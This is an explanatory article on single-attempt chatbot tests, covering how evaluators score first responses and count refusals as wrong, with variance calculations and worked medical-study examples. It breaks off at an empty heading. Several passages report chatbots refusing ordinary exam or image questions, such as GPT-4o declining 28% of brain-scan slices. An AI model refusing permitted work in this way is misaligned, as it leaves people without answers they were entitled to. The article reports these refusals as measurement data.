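# How first-answer-only tests that count refusals as wrong shape chatbot scores

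## What is a single-attempt chatbot test?

In a single-attempt chatbot test, an evaluator asks a chatbot each question once and scores only the first response. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, which produce text in reply to a typed message called a prompt. Researchers test them on licensing exams, patients' questions and medical scans, among other things, and usually publish the result as a percentage.

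That percentage depends on both the chatbot and what the evaluator does when a response is poor, unclear or missing. Under a single-attempt protocol, the evaluator does not ask for the answer again or send any further message. Many evaluators also score a refusal as zero, the same as a wrong answer.

### One test from prompt to score

Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan (2026), in *Patient Facing AI Chatbots in Digital Orthodontic Education*, tested chatbots' advice on eating and drinking with braces or clear aligners. They wrote 40 questions in everyday Turkish, eight in each of five categories such as hard foods, sticky foods and drinks. On 1 May 2026 they put every question to ChatGPT (free and Plus) and Gemini (free and Pro), collecting 160 responses.

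One question was about sugar-free gum and fixed braces. Before scoring, the authors, two specialist dentists, wrote down the safe advice: sugar-free gum can still damage braces, and patients should generally avoid gum unless their orthodontist permits it. They entered the question in a new chat with no added instructions and copied the first complete response verbatim. The free version of ChatGPT replied that such gum does not damage braces, though it may stick. The two dentists then scored the response independently, under a random code that hid which chatbot had produced it.

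The responses were scored on three measures. PEMAT-P, a checklist for patient leaflets, gives one percentage for how understandable a text is and another for how easily a patient can act on it. The Global Quality Score runs from 1 to 5. The third measure is a yes-or-no flag for potentially harmful advice. The gum response was flagged because chewing gum can loosen brackets, whatever the gum contains.

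ChatGPT Plus averaged 99.6% for actionability, against 77.9% for free ChatGPT, 71.3% for free Gemini and 65.8% for Gemini Pro. Three of the 40 responses from free ChatGPT were flagged for harm, as were two from free Gemini, one from Gemini Pro and none from ChatGPT Plus. Those counts are small, and each is based on one response per question. The authors acknowledge that real patients can ask further questions and may get different advice when they do.

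This study rated the quality of responses rather than marking them right or wrong, and the paper includes no rule for refusals. Exam responses are simpler to score. For *Performance of Large Language Models in the Japanese Public Health Nurse National*, researchers entered each exam question in a new chat window in June 2025 and compared the response with the health ministry's official answer. They marked a response incorrect if it was ambiguous or unclear, or if it chose too many options.

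### Sampling, context and access

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. A different token early in a response can change the rest of it, so the same prompt can produce a correct answer on one attempt and a wrong answer on another.

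In *Comparative performance of contemporary multimodal large language models in retinal imaging*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 226 multiple-choice questions about the retina, three times each. For every chatbot, one of the three answers differed from the other two on roughly 40% of the questions.

Advice in full sentences is harder to compare because the wording can change while the meaning stays the same. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, asked three chatbots 150 questions about respiratory health in two rounds in July 2026. Physicians judged the two responses clinically consistent for 94.0% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5, 89.3% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 84.7% with Grok 4.1. Random sampling may not explain all the inconsistent pairs, because a company can change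 its chatbot between rounds without the user seeing it. The term "run-to-run variation" covers differences from either cause.

The response also depends on the context, the text that the software passes to the model along with the prompt. In a running chat this includes the earlier messages, so the discussion of question 11 can affect the answer to question 12. Opening a new chat removes those messages, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories and custom instructions among the other sources that can shape a response. Even a temporary chat can draw on them unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before starting, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. Xiao and colleagues disabled memory and personalisation where they could. Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan mention new chats in their methods, but not memory settings.

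Most chatbots also offer a regenerate button, which draws another random response from the same prompt and context. Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps* explains that its button works only on the most recent response and that users can switch between versions. Typing "try again" instead sends a new prompt, according to the guidelines of Cloudscape, a design system for web interfaces. In a test, this would count as a follow-up prompt, meaning any further message from the evaluator after the first response. Some buttons also offer options that amount to follow-up prompts because they pass an instruction to the model, such as "Add Details" and "More Concise" under the retry icon in Dartmouth's *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?*.

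An evaluator can reach a model through a web interface, the page or app that ordinary users see, or through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send prompts and collect responses. The same model can give different results through the two routes. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's web and mobile apps begin every conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not write, and updates to it do not apply to the API. Xiao and colleagues used web interfaces and could verify only the model name on the screen, not the exact version, system prompt or temperature. Tian (2026), in *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, used an API and could send each prompt with no system prompt, a temperature of 0.7 and a fixed limit on response length. A test through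 the web interface is closer to what a patient would encounter at home, but a test through an API is easier for other researchers to repeat.

### The three rules

Evaluators often apply three rules together, largely to limit human variation, the differences that arise when people word, repeat or follow up prompts in their own way. Under the first-response rule, the evaluator sends each prompt once and scores the response. Under the no-follow-up rule, the evaluator sends no further message, even to correct, encourage or explain. Under the refusals-as-wrong rule, the evaluator counts a refusal as a wrong answer.

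Xiao and colleagues applied all of these rules in their main comparison. They scored the first-round response, sent no follow-up or clarification prompts and never regenerated a response. When a chatbot asked for more information, they kept that request as its response. A full refusal would have received an accuracy score of 0 unless the marking guide for that question said otherwise. None of the 900 responses was a full refusal, so this rule did not lower any chatbot's score.

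Gu and colleagues kept the refusal rule and sent no follow-up prompts, but they ran each chatbot three times and scored the answer it gave in at least two runs. *Do LLMs Have 'the Eye' for MRI?*, a 2025 study of brain scans, re-asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have since replaced, when it refused to assess an image. GPT-4o refused 18,943 times on images that it later answered. It never assessed another 10,006 images, 28% of the total. The researchers counted these as wrong when they compared GPT-4o with other models, so refusals can lower a score even when a test allows many attempts.

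A strict first-response rule makes the no-follow-up rule redundant, because later messages cannot change the score. In practice, the two rules are distinct because evaluators make exceptions for responses they cannot score. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)*, a benchmark published in September 2026, researchers submitted each item once, but if the response to an objective item was ambiguous, they resubmitted the item with an instruction to give a single answer and scored the second response. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* describes a similar exception for refusals, in which researchers resubmitted six refused image questions with a clarification prompt, a message that explains the purpose or context of the question.

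A test can also leave refusals out of the calculation. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused one case in all three runs of an ethics test, *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* recorded three non-responses and calculated the model's percentages from 177 outputs instead of 180.

### Kinds of non-answer

Before marking refusals as wrong, a grader must decide what counts as a refusal. Suppose an exam question asks which of four drugs a doctor should give first after a paracetamol overdose. These invented examples show ways a chatbot could leave it unanswered.

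| Kind of non-answer | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy refusal | The model declines because of its rules or because it treats the request as harmful | "I can't help with questions about overdoses." |
| Abstention | The model declines because it does not know or is not sure enough | "I am not certain which drug comes first, so I will not pick one." |
| Safety block | A separate filter stops the request or the response | A notice appears: "Our safety system stopped this request." |
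| Hedged reply | The model discusses the options and chooses none | "Acetylcysteine and activated charcoal both have a place, depending on timing." |
| Request for clarification | The model asks for more information | "How many hours ago did the patient take the tablets?" |
| Technical failure | The software delivers no complete response | "Connection lost. Please reload the page." |

Refusals include policy refusals, abstentions and safety blocks, but not hedged replies, requests for clarification or technical failures, although graders may mark those wrong too. Some responses are partial refusals. Xiao and colleagues found three, which declined part of the request but still gave usable medical information, and scored them like any other response.

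The wording of a response can mislead a grader, because a model can announce a refusal and then answer anyway. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore collected 3,200 responses from 16 models to harmful requests and classified each by what it delivered. They sorted the refusals by the reason given: a lack of ability, the model's own rules, the wrongness of the request, or none. In 2% of cases, a safety filter blocked the request and the API returned only an error, so there was no model response to classify.

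Anthropic's API labels such cases. From the Claude 4 models onward, classifiers (separate programs that check text for policy violations) can stop a response while the model is still producing it, and the API then reports "refusal" as the reason for stopping, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. The developer can send the request to a second model, which is called fallback. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists the values the API reports for other endings, so an evaluator who uses the API can tell a refusal from a response that hit a length limit. Someone using a web interface may have to judge from the displayed text alone.

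Unlike the other refusals, abstention can be the correct response. *RefusalBench* (2025) tests whether models abstain when the information they are given cannot support an answer, such as when a document gives a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million. A grader who marked every refusal wrong would penalise the behaviour the test is meant to detect.

Technical failures complicate the first-response rule. When ChatGPT reports an error in generating a response, OpenAI advises the user to click "Regenerate", but a single-attempt test doesn't allow this. Karaoğlan and Karaoğlan recorded the first *complete* response, which could allow a second try after an incomplete one. Xiao and colleagues planned to report such failures separately, but none occurred.

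The evaluator's settings can also cause a model to return no answer. Tian limited responses to 12 tokens when asking models for a rating from 1 to 7. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b writes out its reasoning before it answers, and all 1,024 of its responses came back empty. Tian excluded the model from the analysis of that round. A test that counted empty responses as wrong would have given it a score of zero, even if it could have answered correctly with a higher token limit.

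### Accuracy and response rate

The response rate is the share of questions that receive a scorable answer. Strict accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of all questions, so a refusal lowers the score as much as a wrong answer does. Answered-only accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions the chatbot answered, so it excludes refusals. The two accuracies are equal for a chatbot that answers every question.

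Response rates can differ widely between chatbots given the same questions. In *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, six chatbots for cancer information each answered between 36% and 100% of 62 questions. The rate also depends on how the grader treats hedged replies. The researchers counted 256 of the 372 responses (69%) as answers, including 35 unclear ones with phrases such as "It is not clear". Counting those 35 as non-answers would have lowered the response rate to 59%.

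## Why do evaluators allow only one attempt, and does that remove variation?

Evaluators give four main reasons for allowing only one attempt. Students answer each exam question once, so a chatbot should too. A patient may ask one question and read one answer. A fixed rule keeps the evaluator's own choices out of the result. Collecting and grading one response per question also takes less work than several.

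The third reason is about variation, and it is half right. A fixed rule removes human variation, but run-to-run variation stays in the score.

### Copying an exam or a real user

Jeong, Han and colleagues (2024), in *How well do large language model-based chatbots perform*, compared four chatbots with 120 dental students on 52 exam questions about oral radiology, the use of X-rays and other scans of the mouth and jaw. They entered each question once, a "single-input" strategy they chose for objectivity and fairness and to replicate the conditions students face. The students averaged 81.2%. ChatGPT Plus scored 65.4%, Bing Chat 63.5%, and ChatGPT and Bard 50.0% each. The researchers ran the test in July and August 2023 on models that companies have since replaced, so the scores don't describe current chatbots.

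A one-attempt chatbot test is only partly like an exam. Students can usually reread a question and change an answer before handing in the paper. The student score also averages many people's answers, so lucky and unlucky guesses largely cancel out, while each chatbot's score comes from one sitting. ChatGPT Plus got 34 questions right and Bing Chat got 33, so their order depended on a single answer.

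Other evaluators want to imitate a user rather than a student. *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia* (Dinç, Akay and Ates, 2026) studied advice about a disorder in which a low platelet count makes children bruise and bleed easily. On 16 May 2026, a volunteer from outside healthcare asked GPT-5.3-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 40 parents' questions, once each. The researchers had in mind a parent who asks a public chatbot one question and reads the first answer, which they call "one plausible real-world scenario".

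*Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* gives a similar reason for asking 58 questions about vegetarian and vegan diets once each in May 2026. The aim was to capture the response that a member of the public might get on first contact. In *Diagnostic Performance and Workup Efficiency of Large Language Models in Secondary Hypertension*, Gökçay Canpolat, Baş Aksu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to doctors. They gave three chatbots ten invented cases of high blood pressure with an underlying cause, and chose not to repeat them because, they wrote, clinicians typically use a single exchange.

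In *Use of large language model-based chatbots in managing the rehabilitation concerns*, a 2024 study of stroke advice, the researchers accepted only the first answer because they assumed that a patient or carer might not know to ask for clarification. They presented this as an assumption, and a test of chatbots cannot confirm it because that would take data on how often people stop at the first answer.

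Even if every user reads only one answer, different users can receive different answers to the same question. Xiao and colleagues therefore treated the single answer as a reason to ask each respiratory question twice rather than once. They argued that a patient receives one output, never an average, so a researcher needs to know whether the next patient would get the same advice.

Dinç and colleagues acknowledge that a single query cannot measure sampling variation, changes from one date to another, or the effects of hidden system prompts and model updates. Their reviewers found unsafe content in two of Gemini 3 Flash's 40 responses, one about autoimmune testing and one about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. That is 5.0%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 16.9%, and they say they cannot estimate the true rate precisely. Parents who asked the same questions might have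 received safe advice about the vaccine, or unsafe advice on one of the 38 questions that Gemini answered safely in the test.

### Keeping the evaluator's choices out

Suppose two evaluators give the same exam to the same chatbot. One pastes in each question and records the response. The other adds "think carefully", asks again when an answer looks odd, and stops when it looks right. The second will probably report a higher score, and part of that score will reflect the evaluator's own knowledge of the answers. A single-attempt protocol removes these differences in how evaluators word questions and when they ask again or stop.

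Several research teams say they allow only one attempt to reduce variation. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Quality of Sarcoidosis-Related Information Provided by AI Chatbots*, one investigator entered every question on 20 May 2025 to "reduce user-induced variability", and sent no follow-up prompts or clarifications. *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, published in September 2026, used a standard protocol with one run per case to minimise variability between cases and models, but notes that this design could not measure how much a model's own responses vary.

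One of the strictest protocols comes from *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, an October 2026 study of questions about diabetic kidney disease. It prohibited follow-up and clarification prompts, regeneration, role instructions, worked examples and file uploads, which left evaluators very little to decide once the test had begun. Two researchers checked every saved response against the original on the screen.

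In *How Reliably Do Large Language Models Reproduce Vital Pulp Therapy Guidelines?*, Güngör Us, Şahin Mantı and Kaya Mumcu (2026) wrote 26 yes-or-no questions about treatments that keep the living tissue inside a damaged tooth, and tested four chatbots on them. Two operators, each with a separate device and account, worked from an identical list "to eliminate operator-driven variation in wording". Each operator asked every question three times a day for three days, with and without the instruction "You are an experienced endodontist" (a root canal specialist). The chatbots produced 3,744 responses.

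The two observers' results agreed closely. For most chatbots and times of day, Cohen's kappa was above 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that a fixed list keeps differences between evaluators small. We can't tell how large the differences would have been without one, because neither observer was free to improvise.

With the endodontist instruction, DeepSeek-V3's observed accuracy rose and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell, but the chatbots did not differ significantly in how they responded to the instruction (p = 0.079). Any effect of wording matters when comparing studies, because research teams choose different standard prompts. Dinç and colleagues introduced each question as coming from the parent of a recently diagnosed child, while Xiao and colleagues told the chatbot it was responding directly to a patient. A fixed prompt removes differences in wording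 within a study, but two studies with different fixed prompts can still get different results.

The tooth study also shows that evaluators can control human variation without limiting themselves to one attempt. Its operators followed a fixed script and collected 36 responses per question from each chatbot. Asking every question five times and averaging the results leaves no more room for personal judgement than asking once, as long as the evaluator fixes the number of attempts before seeing any answers. Other evaluators can follow the same rule only if they know it, and Erkan (2026), in *The importance of response generation protocols in chatbot-based patient education studies*, asked researchers to report theirs more explicitly.

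### Saving time and money

Repeating questions takes work, especially when researchers enter them by hand. For *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models on European Gastroenterology Board-Style Questions*, published in April 2026, one researcher entered each question five times and waited at least a minute between attempts. In a pilot with 20 questions, responses had settled into a pattern after three or four attempts. The team chose five to balance measuring consistency with practicality.

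Grading answers can take more work than collecting them. Dinç and colleagues limited their test to 40 questions partly to keep expert review feasible. Three reviewers each read 120 responses, for a total of 360 assessments. Running the test five times would have required 1,800.

A multiple-choice exam is much cheaper to repeat, because software can send the questions through an API and mark the answers against a key. Cost is therefore a good reason to allow only one attempt when specialists must read long responses, but a weaker one when software can mark the answers.

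### Is the first response less random?

Coskun, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability, Quality, and Readability of Freely Available Large Language Models*, asked five free chatbots 24 questions about treating a perforated peptic ulcer, a hole in the wall of the stomach or upper intestine that usually needs emergency surgery. They recorded the first response to each question and did not regenerate, retry or edit any. They said this was "to limit the probabilistic response variability" of the models.

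Recording only the first response cannot remove the random variation in a chatbot's responses. The same random process produces every response, so the first is no more typical than the others. If a chatbot recommends the right operation on half of all attempts, its first response is as uncertain as a coin toss. The rule does stop an evaluator from regenerating until a good response appears, but that removes only variation caused by the evaluator. The random variation is as large as before, and with only one response per question, researchers have no second response that would reveal it.

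This does not overturn their main result. Two surgeons rated each response for reliability on a scale from 8 to 40. Claude, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 averaged between 34.9 and 37.8, while ChatGPT averaged 30.6 and Gemini 29.5. All differences between the higher and lower groups were statistically significant, but none within either group were. The tests used the scores on all 24 questions, which already contained random variation from sampling, so the tests allowed for that variation but could not measure its size.

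The graders added variation too. The two surgeons' scores for the same response typically differed by up to 8 points when one surgeon scored higher and up to 10 when the other did. Rules for collecting responses don't affect this variation.

Single-attempt tests can be defended against this criticism because a first response is an unbiased sample of what users receive. If a chatbot answers a question correctly on 70% of attempts, then 70% of users who ask once will get a correct answer, and a single-attempt test has a 70% chance of recording one. Over many repetitions of the test, the average score would match the average that users experience. An evaluator who regenerated only the wrong answers would bias the score upward.

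The reply holds only if the evaluator accesses the chatbot the same way its users do, with similar memory settings. Even then, "unbiased" describes the average over many tests. A researcher who runs one test also needs to know how far its score could be from that average.

### The variance of one run

The possible error depends on how many questions the chatbot sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. Let pᵢ be the probability that it answers question i correctly on a single attempt, and mark each answer 1 or 0. The variance of that mark, a measure of its spread, is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). It is zero when the chatbot is always right or always wrong, and peaks at 0.25 when the chatbot is right half the time.

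If the answers are independent of each other, as separate chats should make them, the variances add up. The score is the sum of the marks divided by the number of questions, n, so the variance of the score is:

Variance of one run = (1/n²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Suppose a chatbot takes an exam with 100 questions. It always answers 60 correctly, always gets 20 wrong, and is right half the time on the remaining 20. On average it gets 10 of those 20 right, so its average score is 70%. Only the 20 uncertain questions add variance, for a total of 20 × 0.25 = 5. Dividing by 100² gives a score variance of 0.0005, so the standard deviation is about 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points.

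About 74% of single runs would score between 68% and 72%, and about 96% would score between 66% and 74%. By chance alone, the same chatbot could score 66% on one run and 74% on another with the same 20 questions.

Averaging several runs divides the variance by the number of runs. With five runs, it falls from 0.0005 to 0.0001, so the standard deviation falls from 2.2 points to 1.0.

Chance affects a comparison between two scores more than it affects a single score, because both scores contain it. Suppose two chatbots both have the probabilities described above and each takes the exam once. The difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 3.2 points, and the chance that either one beats the other by four points or more is about 27%. A reader of the published scores could easily mistake such a gap for a difference in ability.

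Setting the temperature to zero removes run-to-run variation, but it can produce a score that doesn't describe the model people were using. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that setting. In one of his examples, a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between one-third and one, which gives an average score of 67%. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks its likelier answer, and the score rises to 75%.

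### When the questions are a sample too

So far the only source of chance considered has been the chatbot, but the choice of questions is another. Most evaluators want to know how the chatbot would do on similar questions that they did not ask, and another set of 100 questions might have been easier or harder. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, a December 2025 paper, calls the variation in answers to a given question "prediction noise" and the variation from having a limited sample of questions "data noise."

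Miller's method treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen set. To get the variance of the average score, it adds the variance between questions to the average variance within a question, then divides the sum by the number of questions. In the invented exam, these two variances are 0.16 and 0.05, which add up to 0.21. Dividing by 100 gives 0.0021. The square root is a standard error of 4.6 points, about twice the 2.2 points that come from the chatbot's randomness alone.

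Repeating the exam five times cuts the variance between answers to the same question from 0.05 to 0.01, but leaves the variance between questions at 0.16. The standard error falls from 4.6 points to 4.1, and more repeats could never bring it below 4.0. Asking 500 different questions of the same kind once each also requires 500 answers, but lowers the standard error to 2.0 points.

| Test design | Standard error for these exact questions | Standard error for similar questions in general |
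|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, one run | 2.2 points | 4.6 points |
| 100 questions, average of five runs | 1.0 point | 4.1 points |
| 500 questions, one run | 1.0 point | 2.0 points |

The best statistical argument for a single attempt is that an evaluator who can collect only 500 responses, and who has 500 good questions, learns more by asking each question once than by asking fewer questions several times.

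Unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval on the invented exam by about 13%, which is close to the result from a real test. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times with each of two prompt versions, for a total of 15,840 judged runs. On average, a model's five runs on a problem all passed or all failed 79.7% of the time. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by 14%, and no model's by more than 23%.

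Those results come from one set of problems at a fairly low temperature of 0.3. Zhou and colleagues caution that repeats could help more at higher temperatures or on tests with more problems of middling difficulty. Miller gives such a case, in which the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from zero to one across the questions. Running each question twice instead of once cuts the total variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half.

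Zhou and colleagues also worked out how many runs per question give the most precision for a fixed budget. The best number is the square root of the product of two ratios: the variance within questions divided by the variance between them, and the cost of a new question divided by the cost of another response. In the invented exam, the first ratio is 0.05/0.16, or about 0.31. If writing and checking a question costs 20 times as much as collecting and marking a response, the formula gives 2.5, so two or three runs are best. If the costs are equal, it gives less than one, so the evaluator should ask each question once and spend the remaining money on new questions.

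Evaluators who do repeat a test can easily miscalculate its precision. Five runs of a 100-question exam produce 500 answers to only 100 questions. Treating them as answers to 500 independent questions would give a standard error of 2.0 points for the invented exam, which is half the correct figure for performance on questions in general and twice the correct figure for performance on those exact questions. Zhou and colleagues found errors of about the same size in their own data. After they calculated the intervals correctly, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in their ranking were too close to tell apart.

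Repeats help more when the aim is to compare chatbots on the same questions. An exam that is hard for one chatbot is usually hard for the others, so much of the luck in choosing questions cancels out of the difference between their scores. Miller therefore recommends comparing models question by question. In the extreme case where exactly the same questions are easy, hard and uncertain for two chatbots, all of that luck cancels and only the chatbots' randomness remains. Five runs each would then reduce the standard error of the difference from 3.2 points to 1.4. Many medical studies rank chatbots on a shared set of questions, so repeats would help them more than the figures for a single score suggest.

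### What repeated runs have found

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford University, is the largest comparison of web interfaces and APIs. The researchers tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks between March and May 2026. They sent identical prompts to both in five trials, opened a new chat for every question, and switched off memory and other personalisation. They submitted each question to the web interface and the API within seconds, so that a model update was unlikely to affect only one.

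Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the web interface, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6. All seven systems scored lower through the web interface. The researchers added publicly circulated versions of the hidden system prompts to their API requests and changed the temperature and the amount of reasoning, but none of these changes reliably closed the gap. They could not confirm that both routes led to exactly the same version of a model, so some of the gap may come from different models. Whatever its cause, a single-attempt protocol cannot remove the gap, because the two routes differ on average as well as from run to run.

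The same trials measured test-retest agreement, the chance that two runs on the same question are both right or both wrong. It averaged 96.9% through the API and 94.8% through the web interface. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent system, with 98.4% through the API and 97.8% through the interface. GPT 5.4 Thinking had the largest gap between the two, with 96.5% through the API and 90.9% through the interface.

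These percentages give the variance of a score. Two runs on the same question disagree with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is half the disagreement rate. For the web interfaces, this is half of 5.2%, or 2.6%, which gives a standard deviation of 1.6 points from randomness alone on a 100-question test, compared with 1.2 points for the APIs. Both deviations are smaller than in the invented exam, where two runs would agree on 90% of the questions.

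The averages include several benchmarks on which the models score above 90%, and a model that is nearly always right cannot vary much. On AA-Omniscience, a harder test of factual knowledge in many fields, agreement through the web interfaces ranged from 80.7% for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 94.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku's agreement was high mainly because it answered most questions wrong every time, and its accuracy was 11.6%.

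The lowest agreement in the study was 77.5%, for GPT 5.4 Thinking through the web interface on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a word in a sentence refers to. Through the API it was 95.9%. The WinoGrande results also suggest that the variance formula can give too low a figure. The standard error of the accuracy gap between the web interface and the API was 1.6 points in a statistical model that treated the runs on each question as separate draws, but 4.9 points when Wang and colleagues calculated it from the differences between whole trials. Many answers in a trial seem to have become better or worse together, which independent random sampling would not cause. The researchers found no significant effect from the account they used, so the reason is unclear.

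Small tests tend to vary more. The developers of Jais 3, an Arabic-language model, ran each version three times on every benchmark, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. *Jais 3* (2026) reports that almost 90% of results varied by less than one point. The most variable benchmark had only 100 questions, and its standard deviation averaged 3.1 points and reached 4.2. A test of that size would vary by 3.1 points if about 38 questions each had a 50% chance of being answered correctly and the results on the rest stayed the same.

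A steady total can also hide many changes in individual answers. In the invented exam, about ten answers would switch between right and wrong from one run to the next, but most of the gains and losses would cancel out. Researchers saw this in early models. *Trialling a Large Language Model (ChatGPT) in General Practice*, a 2023 study, put 674 questions for family doctors to ChatGPT twice. It scored 59.9% and then 60.4%, but gave the same answer both times to only 83% of the questions. *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice* gave three older models a 335-question exam five times. GPT-3.5 scored between 60% and 62% every time, although between 21% and 33% of its responses changed from one attempt to the next.

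Xiao and colleagues found a similar pattern in July 2026 with newer models. They counted a response as clinically acceptable if it was accurate and safe enough, covered the essential warning signs and recommended sufficiently urgent care. Between the two rounds, the share of acceptable responses fell from 88.0% to 86.7% for ChatGPT-5.5, from 81.3% to 80.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 74.0% to 72.0% for Grok 4.1. The order stayed the same, so a single round would have been enough to rank these three chatbots.

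A single attempt at each question would not have shown how often the advice changed. Agreement between the two rounds on whether responses were acceptable had a kappa of 0.78 for ChatGPT-5.5, 0.68 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.59 for Grok 4.1. The two responses gave contradictory recommendations for one question with ChatGPT-5.5, three with Gemini 3.5 Flash and five with Grok 4.1. For eight of the 150 questions, Grok 4.1's two responses differed by at least two levels of urgency or switched between emergency care and routine or home care.

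## How much does a score fall when refusals count as wrong?

Suppose chatbot A takes an exam of 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. It refuses 30 questions, answers the other 170, and gets 136 of those right. Its strict accuracy, which counts refusals as wrong, is 136/200, or 68%. Its answered-only accuracy is 136/170, or 80%.

The response rate connects the two scores. Chatbot A answered 85% of the questions, and 85% of 80% is 68%. In general:

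Strict accuracy = response rate × answered-only accuracy

This always holds, because the number of answered questions cancels out:

Correct / all = (answered / all) × (correct / answered)

Counting refusals as wrong therefore lowers a score by the refusal rate multiplied by the accuracy on the questions the chatbot answered. For chatbot A, that is 15% × 80%, or 12 points. A chatbot that got 40% of its answers right would lose 6 points for the same 30 refusals.

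If a paper gives only one of the two accuracies, readers can also use the formula to calculate the other, as long as they know how many questions the chatbot refused.

### What the missing answers could be worth

Neither 68% nor 80% tells us how chatbot A would have done if it had answered everything. That depends on q, the share of the refused questions that it would have got right:

Score with every question answered = strict accuracy + refusal rate × q

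Each way of scoring refusals amounts to a different guess about q.

| Assumption about the 30 refused questions | q | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A would get all of them wrong | 0% | 68% |
| It would guess at random among four options | 25% | 71.75% |
| It would do as well as on the questions it answered | 80% | 80% |
| It would get all of them right | 100% | 83% |

If chatbot A had answered every question, it could have scored anywhere from 68% to 83%. The width of this range always equals the refusal rate, so if a chatbot refuses 2% of questions, its score is uncertain by only 2 points because of refusals.

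Strict accuracy is the lowest score in the range. On a multiple-choice exam, it usually underestimates what the chatbot would score if it had to answer every question, because even random guesses would add 7.5 correct answers on average.

Counting refusals as wrong can push a score below the level of random guessing. In *Accuracy of a Vision-Language Model on Challenging Medical Cases*, Buckley, Diao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4V, the 2023 version of GPT-4 that could read images. They used the Image Challenge of the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), a weekly quiz that shows a medical image and offers five possible answers. In one part of the test they withheld the images. Hundreds of the questions consist of little more than "What is the diagnosis?", and GPT-4V often refused to answer them without a picture. The researchers counted these refusals as wrong and say this is why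 its accuracy fell below chance. Random guessing would have scored about 20%.

### How the rule can reverse a ranking

Chatbot B answers all 200 questions on the same exam and gets 146 right, so it scores 73% under either rule. Chatbot A is 7 points ahead of B on answered-only accuracy and 5 points behind on strict accuracy. If A's refusals are credited at chance, A scores 71.75%, which is still lower than B's score.

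Chatbot A would tie with chatbot B if it could correctly answer 10 of the 30 questions it refused. It would be the better exam-taker if it could answer more than 10, and the worse one if it could answer fewer. The published scores don't measure how many it could answer.

If Chatbot A keeps getting 80% of its answers right, it falls behind on strict accuracy when its response rate drops below 73/80, or 91.25%. It could refuse up to 17 of the 200 questions and stay ahead.

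*Do LLMs Have ‘the Eye’ for MRI?* tested three 2024 models on 35,711 slices, each a single cross-section from a brain scan. The models had to say whether each slice showed disease and what type of scan it came from. GPT-4o left 28% of the images unanswered, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and an early version of Grok answered every time.

GPT-4o was right about disease on 74.3% of the slices it answered, compared with 65.6% for Grok. Counting its refusals as wrong cut its accuracy to 53.5%, 12 points behind Grok. GPT-4o also led comfortably at recognising the type of scan, with about 86% correct on the slices it answered, but counting refusals as wrong lowered its score to 61.7%, behind Grok's 66.2%.

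Readers can also use the paper's figures to score the missing answers in other ways. Gemini scored 74.5% for disease, so GPT-4o could rank first, second or third depending on how the missing answers are counted.

| Treatment of GPT-4o's 10,006 unanswered slices | Accuracy for disease | Place among the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 53.5% | Third |
| Give half credit, as for a coin toss | 67.5% | Second |
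| Leave them out | 74.3% | Second |
| Record each one as "normal" | 76.6% | First |

The last result is a poor measure of GPT-4o's skill because about 80% of the slices were normal. A program that always answered "normal" would have scored 80.4%, higher than all three models.

The slice counts in the paper's results text do not add up. The researchers write that GPT-4o evaluated 22,581 slices, but subtracting the 10,006 unanswered slices from the total leaves 25,705. The right and wrong answers about disease in their table also add up to 25,705, and using that total gives both published percentages for disease. The same table lists 22,581 as the number of correct answers about scan type, so that number probably ended up in the text by mistake.

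The scan-type total has a smaller problem, because its row for T1 scans, one of the four types, contains 558 more slices than GPT-4o answered. Dividing the strict score of 61.67% by the response rate of 71.98% gives an answered-only accuracy of 85.7%, slightly below the paper's 85.98%. The wrong slice count has a larger effect on the number of times GPT-4o refused a slice that it later answered, which should be 15,819 rather than the published 18,943.

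### Why leaving refusals out can mislead

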